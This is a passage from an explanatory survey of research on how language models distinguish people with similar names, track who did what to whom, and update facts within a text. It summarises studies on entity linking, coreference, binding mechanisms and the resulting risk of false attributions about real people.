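None of the eight systems scored above 0.35 on the overshadowed entities. The cause was sharing a name with something better known, not rarity alone, since the linkers REL and GENRE scored 0.91 and 0.93 on little-known entities whose names were mostly unambiguous.

Provatorova and colleagues also put each name into sentences that gave no clue to its meaning, such as "This reminded me of [name] today", and treated the entity a system picked as its default. Given informative snippets about overshadowed entities, REL still wrongly picked its default in 50.9% of cases. Human annotators scored 0.96, after the researchers had removed the snippets that either annotator found ambiguous. The annotators chose between only two entities, whereas the systems could pick any, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the systems'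 deficit.

Language models have since narrowed the gap considerably. In *Select, Don't Train* (Polat, Daza and colleagues, 2026), a search program proposed up to 16 candidates with short descriptions, and a language model chose one or answered that none fitted. The scores below are F-scores multiplied by 100.

| System | Source of candidates | Overshadowed entity | Famous namesake |
|---|---|---|---|
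| AIDA (tested in 2021) | its own | 35 | 56 |
| VERBALIZED, a trained linker | its own | 66.3 | 65.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Wikipedia search | 59.7 | 79.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | word matching | 74.8 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | VERBALIZED | 83.8 | 84.8 |

Some bias seems to remain in the bottom row, even though the two scores are close. They are close partly because VERBALIZED put the right entity on the list for 95.4% of overshadowed entities but only 89.6% of famous ones. Dividing each score by the matching percentage gives a rough estimate of how often the model chose correctly when the right entity was on the list, which is about 88% for overshadowed entities and 95% for famous ones.

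Polat and colleagues saw the remaining bias in a sample of 30 difficult cases. GPT-5.4-mini repeatedly took "England" to mean the country when the passage described a football match and the national team was on the list. The model is small by 2026 standards, and a larger one may do better. Even so, the results show that a language model can choose an obscure person despite the prior that made older systems fail, provided that an earlier step puts that person on the list.

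### When the model has no list to choose from

In ordinary use, people give a chatbot a name and perhaps a hint, but no list of candidates. The chatbot has to use its own stored facts to come up with the people the name could refer to.

Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, tested six models on 49 names, such as Apple, Amazon, Disney and Boeing, that can refer to a company or to something else. They first confirmed that each model could describe both meanings when told which one to describe. Then they asked for a property that only one meaning has, such as a founding year or a date of birth. The models used the right meaning 85.4% of the time when it was their default, and 74.5% of the time when it wasn't.

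None of the models took Boeing to be a person when asked for Boeing's date of birth. Even when the question called Boeing a person, Mixtral refused to answer and replied that Boeing was a corporation. It had passed the check on both meanings of the name, so missing knowledge does not fully explain the failure. The models date from 2022 to 2024, and the best of them, GPT-4o, still showed a gap of about ten points (93.9% against 83.7%).

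The result can also be a mixture. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) collects 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, with an average of 4.6 entities per name, and describes how models write biographies that combine facts about several of them. Each sentence may be true of somebody with that name while the biography as a whole is true of nobody. A fact-checker who looks up one sentence at a time would pass it. (Names that merely overlap can also mix while a model is learning.)

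Current models can be much more careful when they are allowed to abstain. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When Names Cross Scripts*, asked five models whether two names from sources on the Mongol world belonged to the same historical person. For example, two different people were named "Oghul Qaimish", and only their dates, relatives and political setting distinguish them. On 108 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol got 4.6% right from the names alone and 99.1% right with a description from the sources beside each name. The first score is low because abstentions counted as wrong. In a larger test with names alone, Sol abstained 96% of the time and was right whenever it did answer.

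Five of the pairs were different people with the same name. The five models got none of their 25 decisions right from the names alone, but with the descriptions they got 24 right and abstained once. The set is tiny and the descriptions were chosen to be informative, but the difference clearly shows how much context contributes.

By contrast, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, never abstained when given only the names. It did slightly better with only the descriptions (94.4%) than with both names and descriptions (88.0%), though that difference could be chance. Adding the names made the model merge ten pairs of people it had correctly kept apart, so a similar name sometimes outweighed good evidence that the people were different.

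Other associations can mislead in the same way. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, used Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet to judge whether 372 pairs of author names were duplicates. Both models judged with high confidence that seven of the pairs were the same person, including Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, whose given names are clearly distinct in Korean. The two share coauthors, apparently because they share a laboratory, and the models treated this good evidence of a connection as evidence that they were the same person.

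This makes the cause of a false accusation harder to identify. If a chatbot wrongly calls Anna Berg a fraudster, it may have mistaken her role at the trial or confused her with another Anna Berg who did commit fraud. The tests that change the relation can't distinguish these errors unless the question also specifies which Anna Berg is meant, for example by giving her employer and town.

### Following a person through a text

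Most mentions of a person in a text are not full names. Coreference is the relation between two mentions of the same entity, and a model that resolves it wrongly can attribute a fact about one person to another without confusing their names. In "Lang had spoken to Berg before he was arrested", who was arrested depends on whether "he" refers to Lang or Berg.

The best-known test is the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. It consists of twin sentences that are nearly identical, but in which a pronoun refers to different things. The classic pair is:

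- The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence.
- The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they advocated violence.

In the first sentence "they" refers to the councilmen, and in the second to the demonstrators. As with "Lang sued Berg" and its reverse, a model that only links "violence" with "demonstrators" gets one of the two wrong. But here a reader also needs to know something about permits and protests.

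*Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first system to beat chance on the challenge scored 57.1% in 2018, and that a fine-tuned language model called RoBERTa scored 90.1% a year later. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) titled their history of the challenge *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. A high score doesn't prove that a system has the common sense Levesque wanted to test, because the sentences had weaknesses that a system could exploit. An average score also doesn't show what happens when a strong association points to the wrong person.

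WinoBias tests that conflict using occupations. In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) wrote sentences that each contain one pronoun and two people identified by their jobs. Syntax alone is enough to resolve some of these sentences, as *The Confidence Trap* (2026) explains. In "The developer argued with the designer and slapped her in the face", for example, "her" must be the designer, because English would use "herself" for the developer. If "her" becomes "him", the pronoun still refers to the designer, but the stereotype that developers are men now favors the developer.

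The three systems that Zhao and colleagues tested, including one neural network, were more accurate when the stereotype agreed with the right answer, by an average of 21.1 points of F-score. Since the sentences with "him" and "her" are otherwise the same, the systems must have been using the association between gender and job instead of the sentence's structure.

The effect is smaller in newer models but doesn't always disappear. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B was still biased toward the usual stereotypes when it answered directly, and that reasoning step by step reduced the bias without reversing it. Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024, so the result can't be carried over to the frontier models of late 2026. Good WinoBias scores from those models would also be hard to interpret, because the benchmark has been public since 2018 and contains only 3,160 sentences. *Datasets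 for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) warns that current models may have seen them in training.

*GRUFF* (2026) tests in German whether a model keeps using the right pronoun for a person after an introductory sentence and up to five distracting ones. Decoder-only models, which process text from left to right like the models behind chatbots, became more distracted as distracting sentences were added, while models that process a whole passage in both directions became less distracted. A court report is closer to this test than to a single Winograd sentence because it moves between a judge, a defendant, witnesses and lawyers, and uses "he" or "she" for several of them.

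### Do mentions of one person cluster inside a model?

The tests so far use only models' answers. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) tested whether activations for mentions of the same entity are close together, and those for different entities apart. The five models were GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

The researchers took about 160,000 sentences in which every mention was already linked to its entity. The entities included places, teams and organisations as well as people. For each mention, they used the activation at its last token. That activation can't reflect the words after the mention, so they gave the model each sentence twice and used the mention in the second copy. They then reduced each activation to 20 numbers, because their measure becomes unreliable in high dimensions, where even random vectors look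 well separated.

To score an entity, they computed the average position of its mentions and formed a cluster around it. Purity is the share of the cluster that really belongs to the entity, and inverse purity is the share of the entity's mentions that the cluster contains. The two are combined as

F1 = 2 × purity × inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity)

Suppose the data contains 10 mentions of Berg, and the cluster around their average position holds 12 mentions, 9 of them hers. The purity is 9/12 = 0.75, the inverse purity is 9/10 = 0.9, and F1 is about 0.82. Both measures are necessary because a huge cluster would include all of Berg's mentions along with many other people's, while a tiny one would be pure but miss most of hers.

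Sakata and colleagues measured how this score changes as names get harder to resolve, and summarised it as an area under the curve (AUC), where 1 is perfect. The models reached 0.8 to 0.9 with names that refer to several entities, and 0.66 to 0.8 with entities that have several different names. Both results were well above those of fixed word vectors, which don't depend on context. The models still had difficulty when the names for one entity were very different, as with the Basque basketball team Saski Baskonia, which was also known as Taugrés. Llama 2 7B scored only 0.5 on such cases.

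The separation comes from information that attention moves between tokens. At layer 0 of Llama 2 7B, before any attention, the AUC for ambiguous names was 0.38. By layer 8 of 32 it was 0.87. Mentions of "Georgia" the country and "Georgia" the American state were mixed together at layer 0 and formed separate groups at layer 8. For entities with varied names, the AUC rose from 0.30 to 0.81 over the same layers and then fell, possibly because later layers are more specialized for predicting the next word.

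These results are good evidence that models represent a name as more than a string. But there are several reasons not to conclude that a model associates facts with the right person.

The most important caveat is that topic could explain much of the separation between things that share a name. Sentences about the country of Georgia tend to mention Tbilisi, and sentences about the state tend to mention Atlanta. An activation that also encoded the sentence's general topic would separate the two without representing either as a distinct thing. A harder test would use two people who share both a name and a field, such as two court reporters called Anna Berg, or one person who appears in very different settings.

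The method also makes the clusters more distinct. The researchers reduced each activation to 20 numbers using linear discriminant analysis, which uses the entity labels to find the directions that best separate the groups. This can't create the result by itself, since the same method did badly on layer 0 and the fixed word vectors. But the clusters may be less obvious in the full activation, and the model may not be using those particular directions.

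Sakata and colleagues tested whether Llama 2 13B can use its activations to identify an entity. They patched the activation for a name such as San Diego into a question asking whether an unnamed X was San Diego or San Francisco. The model answered correctly about 74% of the time at best, compared with 50% for guessing, so the activations do carry identity in a form it can use. Accuracy was higher for entities with better separated clusters, but the correlation was only about 0.18, so separation is a poor guide to how well the model can use an activation.

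Even perfect clustering by person would not show whether a model has the relation between two people right. A model could group all of Berg's mentions together and all of Lang's elsewhere, and still swap their roles at the trial.

### Familiar names and guessed answers

A well-trained chatbot should decline to answer questions about people it has no information on. This requires an internal signal of whether it has information about a person, and researchers have found candidates for that signal.

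In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation down into a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active on names that the model could recall facts about, and others on names that it couldn't. The same features separated known from unknown names for athletes, films, cities and songs.

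The researchers then changed these features while the model was running. Strengthening the known-entity feature made the chat model invent facts about people it would otherwise have declined to discuss, and strengthening the unknown-entity feature made it refuse questions about famous people. The features therefore influence whether the model answers. The researchers had originally found these features in the base model, before it was trained as a chatbot, which suggests that the later training used an existing signal for a new purpose.

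Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The model appears to decline questions by default. Features for known names and answers switch this default off. The model answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model confidently named a sport for him.

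The same thing can happen without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that his name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, even though the model could not recall any of his papers, so it named one that was plausible for someone in his field.

A signal that a name is familiar doesn't identify which person the name refers to. The name of a private citizen called Michael Jordan would presumably activate the same features as the basketball player's, so the model would answer a question about him but refuse one about a Michael Batkin. Bernklau's byline might have had a similar effect by making his name familiar through hundreds of articles that contained hardly any facts about him. Nobody has tested this, and Copilot may instead have drawn on a web page.

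Some guesses don't need this mechanism. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked for the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The paper's explanation starts with training, where the objectives that developers optimise lead to some false statements even when the text is error-free. This account of why models learn to guess is compatible with the earlier account of which names trigger a guess. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 date from 2024, and a newer model may decide differently whether to answer. Sol's abstentions on Mongol names show that at least some current models hold back far more readily when they are explicitly allowed to.

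### Building a list of people from a model's own output

Another way to find out whether a model tells people apart is to record everything it will assert and check whether each fact is attached to the right person. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, did this with GPT-5.1. They started by asking the model for triples about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then asked for triples about each entity those triples mentioned, and so on. After 70 days and about $7,000, they had 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities.

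Each entity has a name, an identifier and a short description. When a new triple mentions "Munich", the program looks up existing entities with similar names and gives the triple and their descriptions to a smaller model, GPT-5-mini. If the triple lists Munich among an actor's notable works, and the only existing entry is a city in Bavaria, GPT-5-mini should create a new entry for the film. Later questions to GPT-5.1 include the film's description so that GPT-5.1 gives facts about the film rather than the city.

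If the program had used names as identifiers, it would have merged 131,990 entities with others of the same name. It would also have split many entities with several names, giving 2.3 million entries instead of 1.6 million. In a small trial on ancient Babylon, the name-based version treated different men called Zechariah as one person.

Hu and colleagues checked four samples of 100 cases by hand:

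| Decision | Error looked for | Errors in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged a mention with an entity of the same name | They are different (false merge) | 2 |
| Merged a mention with an entity of another name | They are different (false merge) | 9 |
| Kept two entities with the same name apart | They are the same (false split) | 0 |
| Kept entities with similar names apart | A duplicate exists (false split) | 5 |

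A false merge is more dangerous to a person's reputation than a false split, because it gives one person another's history. A false split only divides true facts between two entries. The 2% rate is encouraging, but it covers all merges, and many of those probably involved names like New York that are easy to resolve. The rate could be much higher for people with common names, where mistakes are most likely.

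The clusters that Sakata and colleagues found, even allowing for the influence of topic, are hard to reconcile with Hu and colleagues' premise that language models natively have no representation of entities. Models do lack an identifier that stays attached to a person from one conversation to the next. GPT-5.1 could give separate facts about the two Munichs once the prompt specified which one was meant, so it had evidently not blended them irretrievably. The program around the model kept track of which was which across 38 million triples.

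## Who did what to whom within a passage

A model can distinguish Anna Berg from Paul Lang and still mix up which of them sued the other. It is simplest to look for this error using a passage that states who sued whom, because the model then needs no stored facts about either person. It only has to identify each person's role and retain that information until it is asked.

Early tests reversed the roles in a sentence. In 2020 the linguist Allyson Ettinger gave such tests to BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. For example, "served" is a natural ending for "the owner forgot which customer the waitress had", but an odd one for "the owner forgot which waitress the customer had", which contains the same words. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) cite her study in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* as evidence that such models' predictions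 are only weakly sensitive to event roles.

A weak result on this kind of test is hard to interpret, because the model could have misread the roles or lacked information about who usually serves whom. Denning and colleagues avoided this problem by using events that either person could plausibly have carried out.

### Similar sentences and similar roles

Their first experiment started from 94 simple sentences. They rewrote each one in four ways, shown here for "The lawyer saved the author":

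| Change | Sentence | Who saved whom |
|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | The attorney rescued the writer | Same |
| Passive | The author was saved by the lawyer | Same |
| People swapped | The author saved the lawyer | Reversed |
| All three changes | The attorney was rescued by the writer | Reversed |

They gave the sentences to BERT (110 million parameters), GPT-2 Small (117 million), Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B, all released in 2023 or earlier. They took each model's activation at the full stop, where a left-to-right model has processed the whole sentence, except in BERT, where they used a special summary token. They then measured how close each rewritten sentence was to the original by the cosine of the angle between their activations.

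In all four models, the original sentence's activations were closer to those of the swapped sentence than to those of the passive, so they did not mainly reflect who did what. The result was clearest in BERT, where it should hold for at least 95% of such sentence sets, and weakest in Llama 2, where the estimate was 77% to 91%.

People did the opposite, rating the passive as much more similar to the original than the swapped sentence was. They rated the swapped sentence as no more similar to the original than the version with all three changes was. Denning and colleagues analysed these ratings from 117 participants, who saw the test pairs mixed in with unrelated ones that hid the purpose of the study.

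Shared words strongly influenced the models. Even the swapped sentence was closer to the original than "The attorney rescued the writer", which has the same structure and nearly the same meaning.

An overall comparison could miss a role encoded by only a few of the numbers in an activation, so the second experiment looked for roles encoded this way. It used 1,200 sentences in 12 structures, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the milk that was given to the woman by the man". Each had a counterpart with the giver and recipient swapped. The variety was necessary because a classifier can compare roles in simple sentences using only word order and the word "by". If two such sentences name the people in opposite orders and only one contains "by", their roles match.

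The researchers trained a linear classifier to predict, from the difference between two sentences' activations, whether the agent was the same in both. They trained it on ten structures and tested it on the other two, repeating this for every possible pair. Accuracy was mostly below 60%, and chance was 50%. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged somewhere between 59% and 67%, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which structures they held out, so the classifier had evidently not learned a general code for roles.

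BERT's attention gave a different result. Each of its 12 layers has 12 attention heads, and each head computes its own weights. A classifier given only one head's weights between the main words reached 79% with the best head and beat chance with many others. In the best head, the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient in most of the sentence structures, wherever the agent appeared.

So BERT did extract roles, even though they had little influence on its overall representation of a sentence. Denning and colleagues could not run this analysis on the other three models, because those models process each token without using later words. They also didn't alter the heads to see whether BERT's predictions changed, so we don't know whether BERT uses the role information those heads extract.

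### What an overall comparison misses

These models may encode who did what to whom despite the results of the first experiment. The similarity between two activations depends on whatever takes up most of them, but a later layer can use just a small part of an activation.

Suppose an activation had only three numbers, one each for the words, the construction and the roles. "The lawyer saved the author" might be (10, 3, 1), its passive (10, −3, 1) and the swapped sentence (10, 3, −1). The cosine similarity to the original is then about 0.84 for the passive and 0.98 for the swapped sentence, the same pattern as in the models, even though the third number perfectly identifies the roles.

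The classifier in the second experiment is a better test, because it could have picked out that third number. But its task was harder than naming the agent. If a role is encoded as 1 or −1, the difference between two sentences is 0 when the roles match and 2 or −2 when they don't, depending on which sentence comes first. A linear classifier has a single boundary, so it can't separate 0 from both 2 and −2. The classifier's low accuracy may therefore understate how easily a model could read the roles from one sentence.

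No direct replication on newer models seems to have appeared. The closest evidence comes from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), which also studied the activation at the full stop. The seven models studied included Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b. The researchers trained a separate network to reconstruct a whole sentence from that one activation. The network reconstructed simple sentences, such as "The captain helped the baker", correctly every time, at all the layers they tested. The activation must therefore distinguish that sentence from "The baker helped the captain".

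Those simple sentences were all active, so word order was enough to tell the two apart. McCoy and colleagues also used more complex sentences, some of them passive, and typically reconstructed more than half of these word for word. For the complex sentences, a description based on each word's position matched the activations much better than one based on grammar. The full stop seems to hold something like a compressed transcript. A transcript of "Lang was sued by Berg" contains enough information to determine who sued, but the model still has to compute the answer. This could explain why the activations that Denning and colleagues compared followed the form of a sentence so closely.

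In a further experiment, McCoy and colleagues tested whether GPT-OSS-20b uses grammatical roles. They approximated its activations with Smolensky's tensor products, binding each word to its grammatical role. This let them subtract "polite" as a description of the object and add it back as a description of the subject. When they made this edit and asked the model to put "The economists stopped the polite tourists" in the present tense, it responded as if the economists had been polite. Edits that moved an adjective this way worked 98% of the time.

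The edits had to cover many tokens. When the researchers changed a role only at the word itself, the success rate dropped substantially, so information about structure appears to be spread across the sentence. A study of one token can easily miss some of it. (Denning and colleagues also tried averaging over all the tokens, with similar results, but an average can blur what each token contributes.)

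The tensor products also predicted activations for combinations of word and role that the researchers had left out of the fitting, such as a word that had never appeared as the subject. This counts against the scheme that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised, which has a separate feature for each person in each role. The result doesn't settle whether the models represent agents and patients or only grammatical subjects and objects, because the subject of a passive sentence is usually the patient.

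It is also risky to generalise from the older results to models of other sizes, because neurons that carry information about a role at one size may do something different at another. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports that information about roles emerges from ordinary training even in models with 0.4 to 57 million parameters. However, switching off the neurons linked to the agent hurt the performance of the smaller models and improved that of the larger ones.

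### Binding a fact to a person

A model that has all the names and facts in a passage still needs a way to retrieve the right fact for each person. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied passages that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. When asked which city Bob lives in, a model has to answer Bangkok. It knows the capitals from training, but it can only learn from the passage which country goes with Bob.

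They propose that the model attaches a marker, which they call a binding ID, to each name and each country:

1. The model gives the first pair one ID and the second pair another. The ID doesn't depend on which people or countries are involved.
2. It adds a vector for the first ID to the activations at "Alice" and "France", and a vector for the second to those at "Bob" and "Thailand".
3. When the question mentions Bob, it looks for the country with the same ID as Bob.

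In symbols, the activations for the k-th pair are

name: f(name) + b(k)

country: g(country) + c(k)

where f and g represent the name and the country themselves, and b(k) and c(k) are the two vectors for the k-th ID. If this is right, subtracting the average activation at the first country from the average at the second should leave c(2) − c(1), because the particular countries cancel out. Adding that difference to "France" and subtracting it from "Thailand" should then swap their IDs, and the model should place Alice in Bangkok.

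Feng and Steinhardt tried this on LLaMA 30B, a model from 2023. The table shows how often it still gave the answer that was correct for the original text:

| Change to the activations | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' IDs | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's IDs | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Random changes of the same size, to both | 97% | 100% |

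The fourth row is especially good evidence because two changes that each reversed the answers cancelled out when the researchers made them together. That would be surprising if the changes had merely damaged the activations. In another test, altering the model's signal for each name's position had almost no effect, so the ID encodes more than a word's position in the text.

The IDs also carried over between tasks. Vectors estimated from sentences about coloured shapes worked 71% of the time on passages with three people and three countries, where guessing gives 33%. Vectors estimated from short biographies worked only 47% of the time. The swaps were more effective in larger models. However, binding IDs are not universal, since one question-answering task involved a different mechanism.

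Position in the list matters more than the first account suggested. In 2024 Qin Dai, Benjamin Heinzerling and Kentaro Inui identified a direction in the activations that tracks whether a pair came first, second, third and so on, which they called an ordering ID. Changing the activations along this direction changes which fact the model attaches to which entity. On this account, a model asked "What does Ann love?" finds that Ann belongs to the second pair and then retrieves the second item.

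### When the list gets long

Such an index works well for two or three pairs, but Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that it becomes unreliable in longer lists. They separated it from two other mechanisms with a clever pair of texts:

- **First text:** Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- **Second text:** Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

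They took the activation at the last token of the second text, just before the model retrieves its answer, and patched it into the first. The new answer shows what the activation contained:

| Mechanism | What it carries over | Answer after patching |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "The second pair" | jam |
| Lexical | "Whatever goes with Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | pie |
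| None of them | Nothing relevant | tea |

A question like "Who loves pie?" helps explain the reflexive mechanism. The activation at "Ann" can't contain information about "pie", which comes later, so the model can't search for a name marked with "pie". It first has to find "pie", where information about Ann has collected, and get a pointer back to her name from there.

But a patched answer of "pie" could also mean that the activation already contained the answer. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that Ann loved cod, which the first text never mentions. The patched model didn't answer "cod", presumably because the pointer had nothing in the first text to point to. It did answer "cod" when they patched one layer later, after the model had retrieved its answer.

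With 20 groups of words, position almost completely determined the answer for the first and last groups. For the middle groups, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring groups. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms, which are more precise, partly compensated for this. The lexical mechanism contributed most when the answer came at the end of its group, and the reflexive mechanism when it came at the beginning.

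The three mechanisms combine in a way that a short formula captures. The score of the item in group i is

score(i) = w₁ × bell curve around p + w₂ (if i = l) + w₃ (if i = r)

where p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The curve is narrow near the ends of the list and wide in the middle. For Gemma 2 2B, fitted versions of this formula matched the model's answer probabilities with a similarity of about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that used only the exact position scored 0.44, which is worse than treating all the answers as equally likely (0.50).

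The same mixture appeared in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. When the researchers put filler sentences between the groups, up to about 10,000 tokens in total, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became even less precise for the earlier groups.

These results come from patched activations and very regular lists, so they don't show how often a model confuses people in an ordinary article. They do suggest that in a long court report, a model may be most likely to confuse a witness in the middle with somebody mentioned just before or after.

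These experiments also leave a gap in what we know about roles. Every clause in a list uses the same relation, and it is obvious that the person loves the drink and not the reverse, so a model only needs to associate Ann with ale within that passage. But a marker showing only that Lang and Berg belong to the same lawsuit would not show who sued whom.

### Binding the relation as well

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied passages in which each person has several relations. In one example, Sean hails from Phoenix and currently resides in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and is now living in Berlin. A single index for each person can no longer pick out the answer, because two cities belong to Jose. The researchers therefore gave each city two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation, counting both in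 the order in which the passage introduces them:

| | Relation 1: born in | Relation 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1: Sean | Phoenix (1, 1) | Perm (1, 2) |
| Person 2: Jose | Austin (2, 1) | Berlin (2, 2) |

Their full test passages had three entities with four relations each and covered five subjects, including jobs and family ties. GPT-4o-mini had rewritten the passages as short stories to make the wording less repetitive.

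Dai and colleagues then tried to read both numbers from the activation at each attribute, here a city. They used a regression method that finds the few directions in an activation that best predict the two numbers. In Llama 3 8B, two to five directions were enough for a nearly perfect fit, which was best around layer 15 of 32. Plotted along the best two directions, the attributes formed a rough grid, with one axis for the entity and the other for the relation. Qwen3-8B, a newer model of similar size, showed the same pattern.

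To test whether the models use the grid, the researchers moved an attribute's activation to thousands of points across it and recorded how strongly the model favoured that attribute as the answer. "Berlin" should score highest near the point (2, 2). The scores divided the plane into cells, each belonging to one combination of entity and relation, though in some subjects two dimensions were too few to separate all the cells. Pushing activations along these directions also made the models' answers much less accurate, while pushing them along random directions had little effect.

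The question they used was unusual. It doesn't name the relation, but gives an example: "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" By their account, the model answers it as follows:

1. From "Perm", it takes relation 2.
2. From "Jose", it takes person 2.
3. At the last token, it combines them into (2, 2).
4. It finds the attribute in the passage with those two numbers, which is Berlin.

This predicts how the answer should change if one of the numbers is changed. Suppose the example is "Sean to Phoenix", so that the correct answer for Jose is Austin, at (2, 1). Shifting the activation at "Phoenix" from relation 1 to relation 2 should change the answer to Berlin. Dai and colleagues made shifts like this to the relation, to the entity and at the last token. In both models, each shift lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the predicted one. These experiments come closer than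 the binding studies to showing that a model stores relational facts, because changing only the relation changes the answer, while the person and the passage stay the same.

### What an order of mention leaves out

The number 2 means the second relation that the passage introduced, not "lives in". If another passage introduces "sued" second, then whatever Berg sued over also gets the number 2. A model with only the grid could tell that Sean is linked to Perm in the same way that Jose is linked to Berlin, but not what the link is. That is enough to answer the question about Sean and Jose. To answer "Where does Jose live?", a model also has to connect the word "live" to the right column.

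Some evidence suggests that the directions also carry part of the meaning. Dai and colleagues wrote passages in which a man works as a coach and serves as an editor, but hates being a guard and dislikes being a student. His two current jobs were close together along these directions, and so were the two he disliked, but the two pairs were far apart. If the directions only encoded a count, all four would have been evenly spaced. In another test, they shuffled the order of the facts about the second and third entities and could still recover most of the numbering from the first. The relation number therefore depends on the relation itself and not just its place in a sentence.

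This still leaves out role reversal. Some passages describe relations between people, for example that Eric was taught by Jack and works under Nick. But Jack appears only as somebody's teacher, never with relations of his own. In "Lang sued Berg, and Berg sued the newspaper", Berg is first the person sued and then the person suing. The researchers list as an open question what number an entity receives when its role changes partway through a passage.

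They also tested the method on passages that contradict a gender stereotype. One text places a nurse in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, then says that the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. In Tulu 2 13B, a model based on Llama 2, the method identified the right person from the activation at "female" or "male" in 94% of these texts. An earlier method, propositional probes, managed about 83%. Asking the model directly about the CEO's gender gave the right answer in only about 56%. The model had apparently represented the passage correctly, but an association from its training still swayed the answer.

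If that also happens with accusations, a chatbot could correctly infer from an article that Bernklau wrote it and still describe him as the defendant. Nobody has tested this. The grid is also harder to find in text that people wrote. On a collection of real documents, Dai and colleagues could predict the numbers fairly well only for documents similar to those they had used to fit the method.

### When the facts change

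The passages so far describe a fixed situation, but court reports rarely do. A person may be a suspect in the first paragraph, a defendant in the third and acquitted in the last. To describe that person correctly, a model has to replace earlier facts with later ones.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with objects in boxes. A text describes what is in each of seven boxes and then describes changes to the contents, such as adding a watch to Box 1, taking a jar out of Box 2 and moving an apple from Box 0 to Box 1. The model then completes a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". The researchers examined the internals of CodeLlama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B, and ran some further tests on Gemma 2 2B.

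CodeLlama seems to gather the relevant statements all at once when it reaches the question. The models did not appear to take the natural approach of keeping a running record of every box and updating it at each step. From CodeLlama's activations at the end of the text, probes could tell with nearly 90% accuracy whether an object was in the box named in the question. Probes for where each object was, regardless of which box the question named, were less than 30% accurate for objects mentioned in the text (guessing gives about 12%). The researchers also did not find CodeLlama working through the changes one by one in successive layers.

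This makes removal difficult, because a statement that an object was removed has to cancel an earlier one. Tang and colleagues found that the models attach a kind of "removed" tag to the object, which makes them less likely to name it later. The tag applies to the object whichever box it is in, even though the activations also contain information about which box it left. In the original puzzles this shortcut always gives the right answer, because no two boxes contain the same kind of object.

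The researchers used this finding to predict new mistakes, and wrote 300 puzzles for each of three situations in which the shortcut should fail. The table shows how often the model wrongly left the object out:

| Situation | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
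| The text removes a peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

When the researchers erased the tag in puzzles the models had gotten wrong, the missing object often came back. In the puzzles with two pills, it came back in 73% of cases for the smaller model and 74% for the larger one. The tag therefore at least partly caused those mistakes.

The case of the two pills is the most worrying if something similar happens with people. Suppose an article says that Lang and another man both faced a fraud charge, and that the court dropped the charge against Lang. A model that marks the charge itself as removed might leave it out when someone asks about the other man. If the tag fades, the model could make the opposite mistake and report the charge that the court dropped. Both are guesses from an experiment on boxes, in which the larger model did much better and the models had to answer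 immediately, without writing out any steps. A current frontier model can list each person and update the list as it reads, so it doesn't have to combine all the changes at once. None of these studies looked inside a current frontier model, so it is unknown whether one still uses such a tag when it answers without reasoning.

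## How far stored facts follow word counts

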